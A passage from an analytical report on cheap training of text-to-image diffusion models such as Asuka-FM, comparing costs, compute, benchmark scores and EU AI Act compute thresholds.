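plus some smaller terms. The image model can learn useful descriptions of objects faster this way than from denoising alone. The drawback is that the second network has to process the training images too, which is why Yeh decided against REPA for HDM.

Photoroom also trained directly on pixels, without an autoencoder. To keep the sequence short, its model uses patches 32 pixels wide, so a 512-pixel image has 256 patches, the same number as a 256-pixel image in Sony's model. Because the model outputs a picture directly, the engineers could add perceptual losses, which penalise differences in the features that image-recognition networks detect more than small differences between individual pixels.

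The model processed about 113 million images, counting repeats, all from public synthetic datasets. The engineers call it clearly usable but mention texture glitches, odd anatomy and trouble with very hard prompts. They plot evaluation curves but give no final score.

Pixel training may not have been the cheapest choice. *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the same network trained on latents and on pixels, with the same data and compute. The latent version scored higher on GenEval throughout the experiment, which used more than 20 billion training pairs.

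The gap was widest early in training, the only part a 24-hour run covers. The experiment did not include Photoroom's combination of REPA and perceptual losses, which may recover some of the lost speed. Jiang and colleagues recommend training on latents first and then switching to pixels, mainly because pixel models can generate images faster.

### Asuka-FM on one gaming card

In November 2026, Rodrigo González, Olmos and colleagues reported in *Asuka-FM* that they had trained a 206-million-parameter model on a single RTX 4090 in 161 hours. At a rental price of 33 cents an hour, that comes to $53.20.

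Asuka-FM uses SPRINT, which drops patches only in the middle of the network. The first two layers process all 1,024 patches of a 512-pixel image, and the next nine process one patch from each 2×2 group, 256 in total. The program then fills the gaps with a placeholder and adds back the output of the first two layers, which covers the whole image. The last two layers process all 1,024 patches. This made training 1.67 times as fast.

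Photoroom considered SPRINT but chose TREAD because it was simpler and the extra saving was small. For Asuka-FM, SPRINT also had a visible cost in quality:

| Training completed | Cumulative cost | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| 256 pixels, ending with all patches | $22.44 | 0.588 |
| 512 pixels, with SPRINT | $35.64 | 0.480 |
| 512 pixels, ending with all patches | $49.17 | 0.609 |

After the SPRINT stage at 512 pixels, the model often mixed up the colours of two objects, getting them right only 16% of the time. Training on all patches raised that share to 45%. The other $4.03 of the total paid for turning the images into latents before training.

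The training set had only 625,000 images in five equal parts, including photographs, images from Midjourney and images made with FLUX, a much larger image generator. The model went through the whole set about 135 times. An AI model wrote five captions for each image, and the program chose one at random each time, which made the wording harder to memorise.

The GenEval score of 0.609 is well above Sony's 0.46 and Stable Diffusion 1.5's 0.43. Much of the difference may come from better captions and synthetic images, which were not available in 2022. Rodrigo González and colleagues say that larger models are still better at crowded scenes and rare subjects, and that Asuka-FM doesn't reliably render several words of text.

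### Where the 38-fold saving came from

Asuka-FM had the lowest price per GPU-hour of these four runs and processed the fewest images.

| Model | Hardware | GPU-hours of training | Price per GPU-hour | Images processed, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony's model | 8 H100s | 505 | $3.75 | 686 million |
| HDM | 4 RTX 5090s | 1,540 | $0.35–0.40 | 207 million |
| Photoroom's model | 32 H200s | 768 | $2.00 | 113 million |
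| Asuka-FM | 1 RTX 4090 | 149 | $0.33 | 84 million |

Sony's $1,890 excludes the cost of making latents. On the same basis, Asuka-FM cost $49.17, about 38 times less. The published totals are 3.45 × 10²⁰ FLOP for Sony's model and 0.66 × 10²⁰ for Asuka-FM, so a factor of about 5 comes from using fewer FLOP and the remaining factor of about 7 from cheaper compute. The gaming card cost 11 times less per hour than Sony's price for an H100, and by these FLOP counts it did about two-thirds as much work per hour.

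The split is uncertain because the two teams counted FLOP differently. Sehwag and colleagues used a profiler, which counts operations in the running program. Rodrigo González and colleagues used a formula that multiplies all the model's parameters by the number of patches and words. In Asuka-FM, patches and words pass through largely separate sets of parameters, so the formula probably overcounts.

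Their own profiler measurements also suggest that the published total is too high. They imply about 0.33 trillion FLOP for a complete 256-pixel image, while the published total implies 0.70 trillion. The gap is smaller at 512 pixels. If the measurements are right, fewer FLOP would account for a factor of roughly 8 to 11 in the fall in cost, and cheaper compute for only 3.5 to 4.5.

The 38-fold figure itself depends on Sony's high price for an H100. At $2 an hour, it would be about 20.

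### Why some small models score near 0.88

Two other small models score much higher on GenEval than Asuka-FM. Looped-DiT has only 260 million parameters because it runs the same layers several times. It scores 0.874 after 576 H100-hours of training. The large version of MiniT2I has 910 million parameters and scores 0.883, but it trained for 27 days on eight H100s, or about 5,200 GPU-hours. A smaller version took 576 GPU-hours. For comparison, the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1 scores 0.66.

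Both teams fine-tuned their models on BLIP3o-60K, a dataset that Rodrigo González and colleagues say matches the sentence patterns in GenEval's prompts, such as "a photo of three buses". Training on similar prompts can raise a model's GenEval score a lot without improving its images as much on other prompts.

PixelGen, another model fine-tuned on this dataset, fits that explanation. It scores far higher than Asuka-FM on GenEval (0.79 against 0.609) but only slightly higher on DPG-Bench (79.4 against 78.5), which uses long, detailed prompts. Looped-DiT scores 87.0 on DPG-Bench, so it probably does follow prompts better than Asuka-FM, but their GenEval scores are a poor guide to how much better.

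The prices listed for these models are also unreliable. Rodrigo González and colleagues give a cost of $2,016 for 576 H100-hours, but at their stated rate of $2.89 an hour it would be $1,665.

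## Who can build an image generator when training is cheap

Concluding from a $53 training run that almost anyone can now build an image generator requires assuming that a newcomer would pay close to the published sum, that the resulting model does roughly what people now expect, and that the cost of training was what had kept people out. The real cost is higher than the published sum but still modest, and the other two assumptions are weaker.

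### Two effects of cheaper training

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two consequences of falling training costs. They write a model's performance, p, as a function of i, the money spent on computing:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

The function fₕ gives the amount of computation that a sum of money buys, and it improves as chips get cheaper for their speed. The function fₐ gives the performance that an amount of computation produces, and it improves as researchers find better methods. Over time, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls and more people can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The performance that a given budget buys also rises, which they call the performance effect. A developer with a large budget benefits from the same advances as a hobbyist, and can therefore stay ahead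 while older capabilities spread.

Image models show both effects. The drop in training cost from several hundred thousand dollars for Stable Diffusion to $53 for Asuka-FM is an example of the access effect, at least as far as GenEval can measure a fixed level of performance.

Z-Image and Stable Diffusion illustrate the performance effect because their reported training costs are similar. Alibaba's *Z-Image* (2025) reports 314,000 GPU-hours of training on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and values them at $628,000. Mostaque had valued Stable Diffusion's 150,000 GPU-hours at $600,000. Z-Image scores 0.84 on GenEval, compared with 0.43 for Stable Diffusion, and can write long passages of legible text in English and Chinese. Better hardware explains some of the gain, since Z-Image's GPU-hours could deliver about 6.6 times as much arithmetic at peak speed as Stable Diffusion's.

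### What a newcomer would pay

The $53 for Asuka-FM and the $1,890 for Sony's model cover only the final training run, and both projects started from components that others had paid for. Rodrigo González and colleagues took Asuka-FM's text encoder from Liquid AI and its autoencoder from FLUX.2, a large image generator by Black Forest Labs.

Much bigger projects also use the FLUX.2 autoencoder, including a 3-billion-parameter model built at Princeton University (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, *i1*, 2026) and Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Lens. *Lens* (2026) compared four autoencoders by training small image models on 130 million pictures, and FLUX.2's gave the best results and the fastest learning. Part of the saving in all these runs therefore comes from earlier work by Black Forest Labs, which made FLUX.2.

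Captioning the training images can cost more than training the model. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to caption 800 million images for Lens, averaging 109 words each, or about 87 billion words. It leaves captioning out of its compute figure because later models can reuse the captions. At launch, OpenAI charged $8 per million output tokens for GPT-4.1, and a token is about three-quarters of a word. At that price the captions would cost an outsider roughly $900,000, while Lens's 192,000 A100-hours would cost $384,000 at $2 each.

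Captioning can also cost more than training for the cheapest models. Asuka-FM's training set has about 3.1 million captions. Generating them with GPT-4.1, at the length of Lens's captions, would cost about $3,600, nearly 70 times the $53 cost of training. Running an open captioning model on the trainer's own GPU would be far cheaper, but the $53 doesn't include the time that takes.

Synthetic images probably help the cheapest runs most. *LLaDA-Image* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open 6-billion-parameter model from the research group Inclusion AI. It reports that training mainly on synthetic images raises benchmark scores faster at first, while real images give more realistic results after long training. A run of 161 hours on one card stops well before that point. Z-Image's developers instead trained a classifier to remove AI-generated pictures from their data, but they also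 had large internal collections of copyrighted images, which a newcomer lacks.

Developing a model also takes experimental runs that don't become the published model. Zeng and colleagues ran more than 300 experiments for i1, using over 700,000 chip-hours on Google's TPU v6e. The final run took 708 hours on 64 TPU v5p chips, or about 45,000 chip-hours. Because a v6e has twice the peak speed of a v5p, the experiments used around 30 times as much computing as the final run. Google's research programme supplied most of the computing, and the paper gives no prices. Assuming $2 per chip-hour for both chips, the final run would cost about $90,000 and the experiments about $1.4 million.

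Few newcomers would have to repeat those experiments, because Zeng and colleagues published the results along with the code, data and weights. Asuka-FM already uses some of the results. Zeng's team found that a text-to-image transformer can do without adaLN layers, which PixArt-α had only shrunk, and Asuka-FM's designers removed them too. Zeng's team also found that a fairly small dataset is enough. When they cut the number of distinct training images from 88 million to 4.4 million and repeated each one more often, the DPG-Bench score fell only from 85.6 to 84.7.

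A newcomer still has to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. A bad choice can ruin a training run. The best value normally changes with model size, so large models are expensive to tune.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP*, tested a method called μP, which adjusts each layer's starting values and learning rate by fixed rules as the network gets wider. For instance, doubling the width halves the learning rate in most of the network. The best base setting then stays about the same, so developers can look for it on a small, cheap model and reuse it on a larger one.

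Specialists had used about five full training runs' worth of compute to tune one 18-billion-parameter model by hand. Zheng and colleagues instead tried 80 combinations of settings on a model one-hundredth the size, which took 14.5% of the compute of one full run. The large model trained with the settings they found passed 71.5% of human checks on prompt-following, against 70.3% for the manually tuned one. For PixArt-α, a search over five learning rates took 5.5% of the compute of a full run.

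Five extra runs would have raised the cost of Sony's model from $1,890 to about $11,300. A search costing 14.5% of a run would have added about $270. Such a search helps only with numerical settings, though, and many of i1's experiments tested which data, captions and network design to use.

A newcomer using public parts and recipes could probably build something like Asuka-FM for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, plus the time of someone who understands the code. That is many times $53, but most university labs and some hobbyists could afford it.

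### What the money buys

People expect more of image generators than they did when Stable Diffusion appeared in 2022, so the table compares Asuka-FM with several current models on three tests. LongText-Bench checks whether a model can write long passages correctly inside a picture. Qwen-Image-Bench uses 1,000 prompts to assess visual quality, aesthetics, prompt-following, realism and creativity. A dash means the papers cited here list no score.

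| Model | GenEval | LongText-Bench, English | Qwen-Image-Bench, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asuka-FM | 0.61 | – | – |
| i1 | 0.84 | 0.922 | – |
| Lens | 0.93 | 0.937 | – |
| Z-Image | 0.84 | 0.935 | 50.5 |
| LLaDA-Image | 0.85 | 0.923 | 53.5 |
| GPT-Image 1 (closed) | 0.84 | 0.956 | 54.2 |
| Nano Banana 2 (closed) | – | 0.981 | 59.6 |
| GPT-Image 2 (closed) | – | – | 65.2 |

The better open models have nearly caught up with the closed ones on long text. But the open models with known costs took tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to train, and Asuka-FM can't reliably write several words. A small model can score high on GenEval and still fail at long text. DeCo, a research model with 1 billion parameters, scores 0.86 on GenEval, above both i1 and Z-Image, but 0.003 on LongText-Bench.

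Closed models have a clear lead on Qwen-Image-Bench. OpenAI's GPT-Image 2 scores almost 12 points higher than LLaDA-Image, the best open model in the comparison. The gap is about 6 points for visual quality and 24 for creative generation. LLaDA-Image, from September 2026, scores about the same as OpenAI's GPT-Image 1 from 2025.

This fits the account by Pilz and colleagues, in which more developers reach a given level of performance while the leaders move ahead. They also expect smaller developers to catch up where performance approaches a ceiling, as it has in writing text. OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute, so outsiders can't tell how much of its lead comes from better methods and how much from larger budgets.

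Models with similar benchmark scores can also differ in ways that people would notice. Chen and colleagues at Inclusion AI warn that rankings on GenEval and DPG-Bench can differ substantially from human preferences. Lens's 0.93 on GenEval may be partly due to its final training stage, whose prompts often specified counts, colours and positions, all of which GenEval tests. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that i1's pictures look noticeably worse than those of leading open models with similar scores.

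Costs are falling at this level too, though by less than the *Lens* paper's figure suggests. The paper puts the model's training compute at about 19.3% of Z-Image's, based on the chips' peak speeds, at which an H800 is 3.2 times as fast as an A100. Sehwag and colleagues found that the closely related H100 was only 2.5 times as fast as an A100 in practice. At that ratio, Lens's share would be about 24%.

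The saving in money is even smaller, because an A100 costs almost as much to rent as the faster chip. At $2 an hour for both, Lens cost 61% as much to train as Z-Image. With the A100 at $1.50, the price Sehwag and colleagues assumed, and the faster chip still at $2, Lens cost 46% as much. The final training run alone still costs around $100,000 or more for a model near the current open standard.

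### Whether training cost was the barrier

Most people who wanted an image generator didn't need to train one. They could download Stable Diffusion for free in August 2022, and they can now download Z-Image, whose faster Turbo version runs on a consumer graphics card with less than 16 GB of memory. In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that people can use only the AI models they train themselves, but they later treat released weights as another way for capabilities to spread.

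A hobbyist who wants a particular style or subject can fine-tune a downloaded model, which means continuing its training on a small set of chosen pictures. This usually takes hours on one graphics card, and the result keeps most of the original model's abilities. Even Alibaba's post-training of Z-Image, a much larger job, took only 24,000 of the model's 314,000 GPU-hours of training, or under 8%.

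Training from scratch makes most sense for people who need to know or control what went into the model, and researchers are the clearest case. Many leading developers release weights but not training data, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a good result came from the data, the captions or the network. To find out, researchers have to train several models that differ in only one respect.

A single baseline experiment for i1 took nearly 2,000 TPU-hours. Asuka-FM's 256-pixel stage cost $22.44, so a lab could train a hundred variations of it for about $2,200. Findings from those runs might not carry over to large models. Zeng and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own experiments, which used models of at most about 3 billion parameters.

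Companies may want to choose every training image themselves and avoid another developer's licence. The cheap recipes make this harder because most rely on images generated by Midjourney or FLUX and captions written by other AI models. A firm that wants clear rights to its data has to check each source's terms or replace the source. CommonCanvas showed in 2023 that Creative Commons photographs could replace web-scraped images, though an AI model still wrote its captions.

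Other people want a model without a provider's restrictions. The Z-Image and Lens teams used classifiers to screen training images for sexual content. Anyone who trains from scratch can decide what to filter and whether to watermark the output. Artists and medical illustrators may have good reasons to want that choice, but people who intend to make abusive images may want it too.

Cheap training probably adds little to the risk of abuse that released weights already pose. Pilz and colleagues point out that a developer who offers a model as an online service can restrict how people use it, but permanently loses that control by releasing the weights. Someone who wants to misuse a model can already download one far more capable than any that could be trained for $53. This is an inference from cost and capability, not a count of actual cases.

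Cheap training would matter more if developers stopped releasing strong models. Others could then train replacements, and they would do so sooner if training cost less. Models that people had already downloaded would still circulate.

### The EU's compute threshold

Cheap training also complicates rules that use compute to decide which models to cover. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, including compliance with European copyright law. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

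The cheap models are far below that threshold. Sony's took 3.45 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, about 1/290 of the threshold, and Asuka-FM took 6.6 × 10¹⁹, about 1/1,500. The law firm Freshfields notes that an earlier draft set the threshold at 10²², and both models would have been well below that too.

Larger models are closer to the line. Their GPU-hours give an upper limit at peak speed, and 40% utilisation is a more realistic guess.

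| Model | FLOP at peak speed | FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| i1 | 0.7 × 10²³ | 0.3 × 10²³ |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 0.7 × 10²³ |
| Lens | 2.2 × 10²³ | 0.9 × 10²³ |
| Z-Image | 11.2 × 10²³ | 4.5 × 10²³ |

Only Z-Image is clearly above the threshold. Lens is probably just below it, although it does as well as Z-Image on GenEval and long text. Stable Diffusion 1, which did more than most models to make image generation available to the public, is probably below it too. As training becomes more efficient, increasingly capable models will fall below the same threshold.

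However, the threshold is only indicative. Freshfields explains that a model below it can still count as general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range of tasks, while a narrow model above it may not count. The Commission therefore has some room to include an efficient model such as Lens, but a small image generator would be harder to include.

Most people who fine-tune a model also don't take on a provider's duties. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, someone who modifies a model generally takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Z-Image, a third would be about 105,000 H800-hours, or $209,000.

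The EU changed other parts of the AI Act in 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the amendments postponed the rules on high-risk systems and required watermarking of AI-generated content from 2 December 2026. The firm dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026, exactly a year later than the Commission's page does, but this is probably an error rather than evidence of a revised threshold.

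The watermarking duty has no compute threshold. It applies to providers of systems that generate images, including small models far below 10²³ FLOP.
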